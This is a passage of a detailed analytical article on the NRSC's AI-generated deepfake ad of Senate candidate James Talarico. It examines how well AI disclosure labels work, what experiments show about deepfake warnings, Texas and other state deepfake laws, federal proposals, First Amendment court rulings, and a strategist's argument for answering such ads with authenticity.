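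This worry has somewhat better support than the claim that deepfakes swing votes. In the Utah study, people who watched a real video recognized it as real only about half the time, according to KSL. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that doubt follows party lines. In their study, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed that a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was authentic. Doubt about real footage could even help the targets of deepfakes. Talarico told the Texas House in 2021 that God is non-binary, but after a year of deepfakes of him, a supporter who came across that footage could easily assume that Republicans had faked it.

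## Was the "AI generated" label enough?

The ad carries an "AI GENERATED" label in the bottom right corner for almost its whole length, but the label is hardest to read while the fake Talarico speaks, when viewers most need it. According to Dale, it first appears soon after the ad begins, in small text above the NRSC's logo, for about three seconds. While the fake Talarico speaks, the words are fainter and even smaller, and they stay that way for more than a minute. A slightly larger and darker version returns for the last five seconds.

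Whether such labels are enough matters beyond this ad because most state laws on election deepfakes rely on them. Of the 31 states with such laws, 28 require a disclosure, and in many of those a labelled fake can stay in circulation, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026).

### Open disclosure or fine print

Weissman thought the label was nearly invisible and compared it to "an admission of wrongdoing, more than an effort at transparency". He was right that it was hard to see, but his inference about motive is weaker. If labeling a deepfake counts as a confession, campaigns would do better to leave labels off. His case would have been stronger had he pointed out that the committee had a more legible version of the label and used it for only about eight seconds. Even that doesn't prove the committee meant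 to hide anything, since designers often shrink text that stays on screen so that it won't distract.

Farid told Dale that the label did not come "close to appropriate disclosure", because the average person "doom scrolling" on X or YouTube would not notice it. He hadn't noticed it himself when he first looked at the video, even though he examines manipulated video for a living. The American Prospect also said that many voters might miss the "tiny words" and believe that Talarico had recorded the video.

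Kreps, the Cornell professor, saw the label as part of a change in how campaigns behave. She told Dale that they were starting to treat synthetic media "less as something covert" and more as something they could use openly, "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". She suggested that secrecy may have backfired by making campaigns look dishonest. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed fake pictures of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci with real ones without disclosing that any were fake. The next year, a consultant working for another presidential candidate commissioned a robocall that faked Joe Biden's voice, also without disclosure.

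Consultants' opinions fit her account. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 members between March 7 and 15, the week of the ad, for its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reported that 68% of Republican consultants considered an AI-generated ad ethical if the campaign disclosed it, but only 20% if it didn't. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 56% and 11%. But these questions were about AI ads in general, and 65% of all the consultants put deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns.

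Campaigns were less consistent in practice. Cornyn's ad with the Pomeranian didn't disclose its use of AI, while Paxton's ad with the dancing Cornyn disclosed it in small text at the end. In May, an AI-generated attack ad showed Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, checking into a hotel room with two Democratic congresswomen. Its disclaimer was also in small text, at the bottom of the screen, according to The Fulcrum's *My Generation Can Spot the Deepfake. That’s Not Enough*.

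Kreps's and Farid's views are compatible. Kreps was describing what campaigns do, and her account depends on campaigns telling viewers what they are seeing. Farid thought the NRSC hadn't done that. The committee pointed to the disclaimer in its release but did not defend the size or faintness of the text. The release disclosed the use of AI much more plainly than the ad did, but it was written for reporters, and few people scrolling through X would have read it.

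### Whether viewers notice

Political consultants ran the most relevant experiment. The AAPC's foundation presented it on March 25, two weeks after the ad appeared, in a session called *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026). According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the researchers made two versions of a mock ad in which a mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. They filmed one version conventionally. The other used the same script, but they generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions with AI.

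Some groups saw each version with the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and others saw it without. The researchers chose that wording because it was the most generic disclaimer any state law then required. Respondents recorded their reactions moment by moment as they watched. When the disclaimer was in smaller type, many did not notice it.

New York University's Center on Technology Policy found much the same in 2024. Its researchers showed about a thousand people ads for invented candidates, some with one of two labels and some with none, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Brennen, who led the work, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels had small effects, partly because many viewers never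 noticed them. Those labels were full sentences, and the participants had agreed to watch the ads. The NRSC's label was only two faint words, and people who came across it in a feed had less reason to look for it.

The NRSC label's time on screen was in its favour. TV Technology's *Study* reported in 2026 that MediaScience, an advertising research company, had tested AI labels on commercials with 900 Americans. A text label in the first three seconds raised awareness that the ad was AI-generated by 28%, and one that stayed for the whole ad raised it by 36%. But an icon that also stayed for the whole ad did worse than any of the text labels, so a long time on screen does not make up for a mark that people overlook. MediaScience has developed its own AI video platform and has an interest in reassuring advertisers about labels, though that interest doesn't obviously favour one kind of label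 over another.

None of these researchers tested the NRSC's label, so the share of viewers who noticed it is unknown. Farid's prediction still looks sound, because the AAPC's participants missed small type even though they were looking more closely than most people look at an ad on their phones.

### Whether a noticed label changes what viewers believe

In the consultants' experiment, viewers' approval of the ad's message "declined sharply" as soon as they saw the disclaimer. They also paid more attention to the ad and examined it more critically. The foundation called the disclaimer a "cognitive speed bump". Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust more, and viewers who knew less about the technology were more likely to lose trust than those who knew it well.

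The disclaimer also damaged trust in the conventional version, which contained no AI material, so viewers were reacting to the warning itself. Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, concluded that disclosure carries a "penalty on trust and credibility and believability". The AAPC represents people who would have to label their work, and it uses the finding to argue against broad labelling laws. Campaigns & Elections gave no sample size or percentages, so the size of the penalty is hard to judge. Two years earlier, the NYU team had tested how these labels affect voters' trust, although Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* billed this study as the first empirical research on the subject.

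FiftyPlusOne applied the consultants' finding to Talarico in June, when Citizens for Sanity released its singing deepfake of him. It suggested that a labelled fake could make voters more sceptical of what the ad claims about him, and of later, more credible ads making the same claim. That is possible, but the consultants' ad showed its own sponsor, a candidate speaking for himself, so distrust of the message counted against him. The NRSC's ad instead shows the candidate it is attacking.

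The NYU experiment included attack ads. Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ads had no label. Adding a label lowered their opinion of the attacker but did not change their opinion of the target, which Brennen said his team had not expected. If the same happened in Texas, viewers who noticed the label would have thought somewhat less of the NRSC but no better of Talarico.

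Even that harm would have been small for the committee, because in March viewers who resented the ad had no Republican nominee to blame. Brennen's team also found that labels lowered people's ratings of candidates from their own party, or with no stated party, but not necessarily of the other party's candidates, whom they already rated low. The NRSC therefore risked losing the most goodwill among Republicans, who were probably the viewers most willing to forgive it.

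Schiff, the Purdue professor, went further, saying in a Reuters story also carried by The Express Tribune (2026) that research suggests disclaimers do not effectively prevent false ads from persuading voters. The story doesn't identify the research, but three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, published that January, fit his description. In two of them, people watched a video in which a fictional official named John Carter apparently admitted to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake.

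The warning helped a good deal. In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who had read the specific warning. In a comparison group that heard noise over the incriminating words, the figure was 10.4%. In the third experiment, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, a warning cut the figure from 87.5% to 56%. Warnings therefore leave much of the effect in place, and Schiff's remark is too strong only if it means that they do nothing.

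Each group had only 34 to 56 people, and the setting may have made the effect look more persistent than it is. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what the video showed, and they may have taken a question about his guilt as an invitation to treat the video as evidence within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

A larger follow-up supports the main result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness names a fictional politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less likely to blame him, but they still blamed him more than people who had seen no video did.

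In all these experiments, people read a full-sentence warning, followed by a definition of a deepfake, before the video started. The results are better read as a generous estimate of what a label can do than as a measure of the NRSC label's effect.

Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes on 1,601 Americans. Nearly everyone who was told that an AI wrote the message believed the label, but the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded people who saw no label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw an AI label on a chatbot remembered it, but the chatbot still changed their opinions as much as it changed those of people who saw no label.

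The source of an argument for paying athletes matters little, as with the housing script in the Utah study, but a video of a confession is evidence only if the person really confessed. The NRSC's ad contains both kinds of material. A viewer who notices the label has good reason to disregard the smile, the voice and the added remarks. But the posts are real, and the label gives no reason to disregard them, so even a perfectly effective label would have left Talarico to answer for "God is non-binary".

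### An invented mayor and a real Senate nominee

The experiments with invented candidates leave out what voters already know. Nobody had an opinion of the mock mayor before seeing the ad, so a disclaimer could easily shape their whole impression of him. But many Texans had voted for or against Talarico a week earlier, or heard him on a podcast. The label would have confirmed some viewers' suspicion that he doesn't talk like that. Others already disliked him and would have had little reason to change their minds because of a two-word label.

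However, the Amsterdam experiment with the fake Nancy Pelosi suggests that familiarity doesn't necessarily protect a politician. *The (Un)desirable shield* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied warning labels on AI disinformation about real candidates, surveying 2,373 Americans about the 2024 presidential election. But it measured the effects people perceived on themselves and the public, which may be quite different from changes in their opinion of a candidate.

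### What the two words leave out

A larger label would have been easier to see, but "AI generated" would still have been vague. In *AI Kills Trust and Followers Don't Matter Anymore* (Ryan, 2026), the founder of an influencer-marketing firm reported that viewers in the consultants' study disagreed about what the disclaimer meant. Some thought the whole ad was fake, and others thought someone had edited a small part of it. Either reading would mislead viewers of the NRSC's ad. People who thought everything was fake would wrongly conclude that Talarico never wrote the posts, while people who suspected light editing could still believe he had said "So true, so true."

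The consultants' association now rejects this kind of label. AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, a set of professional standards, advises members that "AI-generated content" gives voters no information about what is real. It suggests more specific labels, such as "Synthetic voice" for cloned audio that may use the speaker's own words. That label fits the fake Talarico's reading of the posts quite well. However, the framework makes disclosure optional when a campaign can prove its claim from an independent source, which it should cite, and the posts would meet that requirement.

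The added remarks are different, because the framework lists synthetic audio of "words the opponent never said" among its examples of material that members should not distribute, even with a disclosure. It exempts "clearly stylized" content, but the NRSC had not defended the ad as parody. The framework has no legal force, and the NRSC may not have had it in March, because it draws on the foundation's research. Still, it comes from a trade group that wants fewer labelling rules, and by its standard the NRSC needed to cut the added remarks, however large it made the label.

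## Calls to make such ads illegal

No law in force in March 2026 clearly barred the NRSC from posting the ad. Texas had one of the country's strictest bans on political deepfakes, but it applied only in the 30 days before an election, and Congress had passed no law on AI in campaign ads. Several critics called for new rules, some of which would not have stopped this ad.

### Who asked for what

In response to the ad, Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, wrote on X that such deepfakes are "dangerous and wrong", Dale reported. Kim wanted protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted", but didn't say whether he meant a ban, a label or a right to sue. Some states already come close to protecting everyone by giving people a legal right to their own face and voice. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate could sue over an AI imitation much as a company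 sues over a trademark, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

Public Citizen wanted the FEC to treat deceptive AI in campaign messages as "fraudulent misrepresentation", which federal law already prohibits. It also wanted Congress to ban the practice and require prominent labels on AI-generated content.

The bluntest demand, "This Should Be Illegal", was the headline of Common Dreams' article about the ad. The headline has quotation marks, but the article's text quotes nobody saying those words. The article embedded two X posts, one by Dale alongside a passage about a doctored White House photograph, and one by Micah Erfan just after the description of the ad. Erfan is the likeliest source of the phrase, but this is a guess, because the repost of the article that preserves the links to the posts doesn't include their wording.

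In June, the tech journalist Taylor Lorenz responded to Citizens for Sanity's unlabeled singing deepfake by saying that "undisclosed AI political advertising" should be "illegal yesterday". Taken literally, her demand would not cover the NRSC's ad, which was labeled. Common Dreams (2026) also quoted Frank DeVito, a conservative lawyer who called Talarico "awful". DeVito did not ask for a ban, but he said that using AI to make an opponent say things he hadn't said was "not good".

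### The ad under Texas law

Texas made some election deepfakes a crime in 2019. Under the state's *Election Code*, a person commits an offence by making a deepfake video and putting it into circulation, directly or through others, during the last 30 days before an election, with the aim of injuring a candidate or influencing the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail. The code defines a deepfake as a video made "with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality".

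The ad shows an action that did not occur, since Talarico never stood in front of a Texas flag and read out his posts. The NRSC's defence that the words were real doesn't help, because the test under the statute is whether the action happened, not who wrote the words. Intent to injure a candidate is also easy to show for an attack ad.

Intent to deceive would be harder to prove. The NRSC could point to its AI label and to the press release announcing its use of AI. A prosecutor could reply that the label was faintest while the fake Talarico was speaking, and that the committee had written some of his lines while telling the public that the words were his. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Texas among four states that prohibit deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. The Texas statute has no exemption for labelled videos, but a label is still evidence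 of the maker's intent. A jury could reasonably decide either way.

A prosecution over the ad would not have reached a jury, because the NRSC posted it 237 days before the November 3 general election and 76 days before the Republican runoff. A prosecutor might have argued that the committee was still distributing the ad if it remained online in October, but that case would have been much weaker than one about a new video.

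The law may not apply to US Senate races. Common Dreams reported in June that it covers only state races. The section on deepfakes contains no such limit, but it is part of Title 15 of the code, which does not apply to candidates for federal office (section 251.006, "Federal Office Excluded"). Common Dreams was therefore probably right, although a prosecutor might argue that the exclusion protects federal candidates but not the committees that attack their opponents.

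*Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reports that Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, complained to the Travis County Sheriff's Office about two AI videos of her posted by Patrick, the Republican incumbent. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes the ads as showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". She filed the complaint on September 19, 45 days before Election Day but exactly 30 days before early voting began, and argued that the law's 30-day period should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's spokesman replied that the videos were "an obvious parody" and that the campaign had not published them within 30 days of the election. The campaign took them down the next day.

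Even if Goodwin was right about early voting, the NRSC's ad came out more than six months too soon. Her complaint also shows that a case can depend heavily on intent to deceive. Patrick could plausibly say that a pun on a football shirt was a joke, while the NRSC had insisted that its ad was accurate.

### Attempts to change the Texas law

Talarico had tried to remove the 30-day limit himself. In 2025, as a state representative, he introduced *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have made a deceptive election deepfake a crime at any time. It would also have created a lesser offence for altered images. A clear label would have been a defence to the lesser offence, but not to making a deepfake video. González's *H.B. No. 401* would simply have deleted the 30-day limit, and a 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended it to 90 days. None of these became law.

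There was a good argument for removing the limit. Zelly Martin, the communication scholar, told Tuquero that by the time the Texas ban takes effect, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done". But Talarico's bill might not have helped him against the NRSC, because it kept both the requirement of intent to deceive and the exclusion for federal office.

A different bill that got further that year would have required disclosure in political ads that used AI or substantially altered real images. It passed the Texas House but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune. The NRSC's ad already disclosed its use of AI, so the bill would have affected it only if the rules had required a larger or clearer label.

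### What other states do

Published counts of states with laws on political deepfakes range from 28 to 31, mostly because legislatures kept passing new laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) recorded an increase from 21 to 28 over the year, and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* (2026) still listed 28 on January 9, 2026. That spring, lawmakers in Vermont and Tennessee passed bills (State and Federal Communications, 2026), and Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* counted Maryland as the 30th state. MultiState counted 31 by July.

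Walker also reported in October that about 31 states had laws on political deepfakes, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. FiftyPlusOne had cited the same organisation for "at least 29" in June, so that list was probably a little behind. The number 28 in Walker's article refers to states that require disclosure. The total of 31 includes California and Hawaii, where courts have blocked enforcement, so candidates can use fewer laws than the total suggests.

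Of the first 20 states to pass laws on election deepfakes, 17 required a label and three (California, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited deceptive content, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). By July 2026, MultiState listed Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the states that ban deceptive deepfakes even with a label. Laws that apply only before an election usually cover the last 90 days, which would also have excluded an ad posted in March.

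Hawaii's law covered a much longer period, from early February of each election year until the general election. It exempted a labelled video only if the label stayed on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text in the video. The NRSC's label would have failed that test because the posts on screen were in larger type. But a federal judge had struck down the law on January 30, less than six weeks before the ad appeared.

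Candidates with no useful law to invoke have sent warning letters. In September, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, told her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, to stop posting AI videos that attributed false statements to her. Walker reported that Van Orden replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

### The FEC and Congress

Public Citizen had petitioned the FEC in 2023 for a rule on deceptive AI in campaign ads. In September 2024, the commission declined to write one and instead issued an interpretation stating that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. A Common Dreams headline quoted a watchdog group calling the refusal a "shocking failure".

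The interpretation does little about the NRSC's ad because the underlying ban is narrow. Apart from a rule against fraudulent fundraising, it prohibits candidates and their agents from falsely presenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate on a matter that damages that candidate. Congress wrote it for tricks such as a letter on a rival's forged letterhead. The NRSC is a party committee and posted the ad from its own account with its own logo. It misrepresented what Talarico said but did not pretend that the ad came from his campaign. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to treat misrepresenting a candidate's words as a form of falsely speaking for the candidate, but it is doubtful that the text of the statute allows that.

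Members of both parties in Congress have proposed changing the law. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, sponsored by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Josh Hawley, would ban materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, proposed by Klobuchar and the Republican Lisa Murkowski, would require labels. A Senate committee approved both bills in May 2024, but neither became law. According to a summary by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act would have made deceptive AI audio in paid political communications a crime, with up to two years in prison. Because that bill covered only paid communications, it could have excluded a video that a committee posted on X without paying to promote it.

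In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act. It would extend the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to content made wholly or partly with AI and drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be "damaging", according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026). The bill draws on recommendations to Congress from FEC commissioners of both parties. It therefore comes closest to what Public Citizen had asked the FEC to do on its own.

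A 2025 budget bill in Congress originally included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which could have blocked state deepfake laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### The First Amendment objection

The main objection to a ban is that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and this protection covers much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements are generally unprotected. Fraud and defamation are exceptions, but they usually require proof of actual harm. A law that singles out false videos about candidates must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

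Two federal judges applied this test to state deepfake laws before the ad appeared, and both laws failed. Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against California's law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case that began with Christopher Kohls's parody video of Kamala Harris. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But he found that the state had not shown that milder measures, such as defamation suits, fact-checking and replies from the target, would fail. The law let anyone who received a deceptive video sue its maker. Mendez suggested that a narrower law might let only the harmed candidates sue, or might cover false statements about when and where to vote.

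Mendez also found the law too vague, because it depended on whether a video was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects. His example was a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. The NRSC's ad is an easier case, since a Republican committee plainly did not post it to help Talarico, but a statute has to work for every video it covers.

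Judge Shanlyn Park of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii reached a similar result in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), a suit by a satirical website and a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. Park agreed that the state had a compelling interest but found its law was not narrowly tailored. The law punished people for disregarding a mere "risk" of harm to a candidate. She added that enforcement would probably be one-sided, because people don't sue over fakes that help them. A week after the NRSC posted its ad, Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called her decision "an important First Amendment victory for satiric commentary".

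Enforcement is especially worrying in an election because the officials who decide which videos are deceptive usually belong to a party, and some are candidates. Paxton, for instance, was still attorney general of Texas while he ran against Talarico. A broad ban also requires evidence of harm, and Park noted that Hawaii's record did not show whether lawmakers had considered any example of a deepfake affecting an election.

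The Texas law has not faced the same challenge, but TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) reported that a state appeals court held the neighbouring subsection unconstitutional in 2023. That subsection makes it a crime to misrepresent who is behind a campaign message. The state's highest criminal court agreed to review the decision.

The rulings leave more room for regulation than their results suggest. Both judges accepted the states' reason for acting and objected mainly to how broad the laws were. The people who sued were satirists. California's law exempted satire only if it carried a label so large that it could fill the screen, so Wiley Rein is not quite right to attribute both defeats to missing exemptions for satire. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The NRSC could hardly make that complaint about its ad, which it had presented as accurate and already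 labelled. It could still argue that any compelled label on political speech must pass strict scrutiny, and Mendez agreed with that principle.

The alternatives Mendez preferred would have done little about this ad. Talarico's campaign could reply, but it never told voters which lines the NRSC had invented. A defamation suit would probably have failed. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about made-up quotations, the Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words does not prove a knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. Talarico still held the principles behind his posts, so the NRSC could argue that "So true, so true" had only exaggerated his opinion.

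### Real words in a fake mouth

Most deepfake laws seem to have been written to address invented statements, but the ad consists mainly of real ones. The table compares how four measures would treat the ad's two parts. It omits dates, labels and whether a state law can apply to a Senate race. The assessments are interpretations of the measures' wording, since no court has ruled on the ad.

| Measure | What it targets | Reading the real posts | Added remarks |
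|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law | Deceptive video of a real person doing something that never happened | Covered, if the NRSC meant to deceive | Covered, on the same condition |
| Hawaii law (blocked) | Believable ads showing speech or conduct that did not occur | Probably covered, because Talarico wrote the words but never performed them | Covered |
| California law (blocked) | Seemingly authentic recordings likely to harm a candidate | Probably covered | Covered |
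| AI Ads Act (proposed) | Fraudulent use of a likeness or voice to misrepresent a candidate's positions | Probably not covered where he still holds the position | Unclear, because they express an attitude and no policy |

The First Amendment objection is strongest against a ban on reading the posts aloud. Voters have a legitimate interest in what a Senate candidate has written, and a campaign may hire an actor to read it in a mocking voice. Mendez quoted the Supreme Court's earlier statement that speakers, not the government, know best "what they want to say and how to say it". Supporters of a ban can reply that the NRSC could convey the same information by showing the posts as text. That is true, but requiring text would let the government choose a duller way to present a true statement.

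The added remarks are much harder to defend. They don't inform voters of anything Talarico wrote, and their effect depends on viewers believing, at least for a moment, that he said them. A law limited to realistic fakes of words a candidate never said or wrote would be narrower than the California and Hawaii laws and would have a better chance in court. Courts might still strike it down, because *Alvarez* protects some deliberate lies, and lawmakers would still have to deal with parody.

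The NRSC could also have complied with such a law by cutting the added remarks and keeping the cloned voice, the smile and all the posts. Lawmakers who object, as Farid does, to the cloned voice reading the posts at all would need a broader ban, which courts are more likely to strike down.

### After the November 2026 elections

After the elections, federal law still had no specific rule for AI in campaign ads. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reported that Democrats had wanted to require disclosure if they won Congress. They won both houses and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Bills that have not passed by then, including the AI Ads Act, expire with the old Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

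A federal ban would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump's own account regularly posts fake videos ridiculing his opponents, so his support for a strict law is doubtful. Klobuchar has Republican co-sponsors, so Congress is not divided entirely by party on the subject.

A disclosure rule is more likely than a ban, since both parties have supported the idea and most states have such rules. The NRSC's ad already carried the words "AI generated", so a rule requiring only those words would not have changed it. A rule that also set a minimum size and contrast would have forced the committee to make the label readable, but would still have allowed every line of the script.

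## The Bulwark's case for answering with authenticity

In *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath offered candidates a way to beat videos like the ad without waiting for a new law. He argued that a deepfake does little harm to a candidate whom voters can see for themselves. The essay appeared the following week in The Bulwark, a news and opinion site founded by conservative critics of Trump. Flugrath runs communications at Fair Fight Action, a voting-rights group founded by the Georgia Democrat Stacey Abrams, and has worked on campaigns in Georgia and Florida.

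### The argument

"Psyops" is short for psychological operations, a military term for attempts to influence how people feel and behave. Flugrath thinks the NRSC wanted to make Talarico, a "normal, grounded teacher," seem slightly strange and had no interest in debating his ideas. In his view, the posts cover Talarico's lips to make his face harder to read, the echoes of "white men" and "pronouns" mark him as culturally suspect, and the meme scream makes his convictions look embarrassing.

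According to Flugrath, the deepfake works only on people who never see the real candidate. Talarico had posted many videos of himself. He had also argued with a Fox News host about gerrymandering and quoted scripture in a hearing against a bill to put the Ten Commandments in every classroom. Flugrath expected voters who had seen such footage to find the man in the ad unconvincing. He even thought the NRSC had helped Talarico by having the deepfake read the posts aloud, which "essentially cut a trailer for Talarico's core values". He advised skipping the fact-checks, standing by the posts and responding with a show of character.

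The theory behind this comes from *The Political Brain* (2007) by the psychologist Drew Westen. In The Bulwark essay's summary, voters respond first to emotional tone and nonverbal cues, so music, voice and framing leave an impression well before any policy argument registers. If that is right, a fact-check corrects what people think about an ad but doesn't change how it made them feel, and a candidate needs to replace that feeling with another.

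Flugrath borrows two of Westen's examples. In 1988, a group supporting George H. W. Bush ran an ad about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had attacked a couple after failing to return from a prison furlough in Massachusetts. Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, was the state's governor at the time of the attack. The ad showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. In 2000, a Republican National Committee ad against Al Gore flashed the word "RATS" on screen for a fraction of a second.

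### How well the theory fits the ad

The comparison with Horton is fairly good, because the NRSC's second voice repeats "white men" but leaves out "radicalized", which makes a racial appeal through emphasis alone. "RATS" is a poor match. Nobody watching the NRSC's ad could miss the echo, the posts are on screen in full, and a Texan didn't need a hidden cue to dislike the line about God.

Flugrath has no direct evidence of why the committee put the posts over Talarico's mouth. It may just have wanted to hide bad lip-syncing. The one flaw Farid noticed was a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

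The two historical examples also raise a problem for the claim that exposure protects a candidate. Dukakis and Gore were presidential nominees whom voters had, by the autumn, watched for months in speeches and debates. Either the ads did the damage Westen's theory suggests even though voters had seen the real candidates, or they did little damage and are weak evidence for the theory.

The "trailer" claim is even harder to reconcile with Westen. If tone matters more than words, people who heard the posts in a smug voice, with a hollow echo and a scream, mostly took in the smugness and the scream rather than a moral message about protecting transgender people. Flugrath also writes as if the ad used only Talarico's "own words", overlooking the remarks it added. The advice to double down on the posts didn't suit a candidate who was telling interviewers he would now phrase some of them differently.

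### The evidence that such videos fail

Flugrath's main evidence is a poll about the government shutdown of autumn 2025. In NBC News' *Poll*, which began a week after the NRSC posted its deepfake of Chuck Schumer, 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed congressional Democrats. Flugrath concluded that attention on X "doesn't mean it was effective in changing voters' minds in real life".

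That sentence is true, but the poll doesn't show that the video failed either. NBC asked about blame, and the result doesn't compare people who had seen the video with people who hadn't. Republicans were also behind before the video existed. Marist Poll's *Government Shutdown, September 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,477 adults between September 22 and 26. *Poll* (Montanaro, 2025) reported that 38% would blame Republicans for a shutdown, 27% Democrats and 31% both parties.

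The gap was therefore 11 points before the shutdown and 10 points in NBC's poll, but the similarity means little because the questions differed. Marist's respondents could blame both parties. NBC's 52% combined those who blamed the president with those who blamed his party in Congress, as the network's analyst Steve Kornacki explained in The Daily Beast's *NBC's Data Guru Reveals Who Americans Blame for Shutdown*. When Quinnipiac University asked only about the parties in Congress, the gap was 6 points (*Who Is More Responsible for the Government Shutdown?*, 2025).

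Following one pollster over time is a better way to look for an effect. *Government Shutdown Week 3* (Seifert, Russell and colleagues, 2025), published on October 22 by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found no shift in blame over the previous two weeks. A week later, *Government Shutdown Week 4* (Russell, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Republicans' disadvantage had grown from 10 points to 14. So the video did not turn the public against Democrats. But the threat to federal food aid that week is a likelier reason for the change than a backlash against the deepfake.

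Flugrath also doesn't mention that, according to the NBC News story, voters blamed Democrats more than they had in some past shutdowns. A Republican strategist could attribute that to the Schumer video, and would have about as much evidence as Flugrath does.

His second example is a campaign he worked on. In 2018 Nikki Fried ran for agriculture commissioner in Florida on protecting land and water, fixing background checks for concealed-weapon permits, and helping medical marijuana patients and hemp growers. She was the only Democrat to win statewide that year, and Flugrath credits "showing up as who she was" and working on problems people felt. Her opponent did not use a deepfake, so the race isn't evidence of how to answer one. Fried also won by fewer than 7,000 votes out of about eight million, while the Democratic senator on the same ballot lost by about 10,000. Authenticity may have helped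 her, but many other things could explain a difference that small.

The remaining example is Talarico's "I approve this message" post, which responded to real footage of a sermon. Flugrath says it outperformed the Republicans' post "sixfold" but doesn't say what that figure measures. If it counts views or likes, it is the kind of online success Flugrath had just dismissed when the NRSC achieved it with Schumer.

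The advice to skip fact-checks has somewhat better support. Fact-checks failed to repair reputations in the Amsterdam experiment with the fake Nancy Pelosi, as Westen's theory would predict. But they did help in Dan's experiment, and neither result shows whether more footage of the real politician would do better. The Amsterdam experiment also counts against Flugrath, because the people most affected were a politician's admirers, whose warm impression didn't protect the target.

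Talarico eventually did both in an October ad. He says he doesn't have to use AI, and he walks among television sets showing the attacks on him and denies them one by one, including the charge that he supports "sex change surgeries for kids".

### Exposure or rules

Flugrath and Public Citizen agreed that the ad was manipulative. Weissman looked to regulators and Congress to deal with it. Flugrath didn't ask for any new law in his essay, and relied instead on Talarico and on voters who had seen enough of him to discount the ad.

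A campaign can follow Flugrath's advice immediately, and no judge can strike it down. But it leaves all the work to the person under attack, and it costs money. Talarico had the money. He spent $16.6 million on advertising in the two weeks to October 11, according to the table of Senate races in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Even so, his side accounted for only 27% of the $96 million spent on the race in those weeks.

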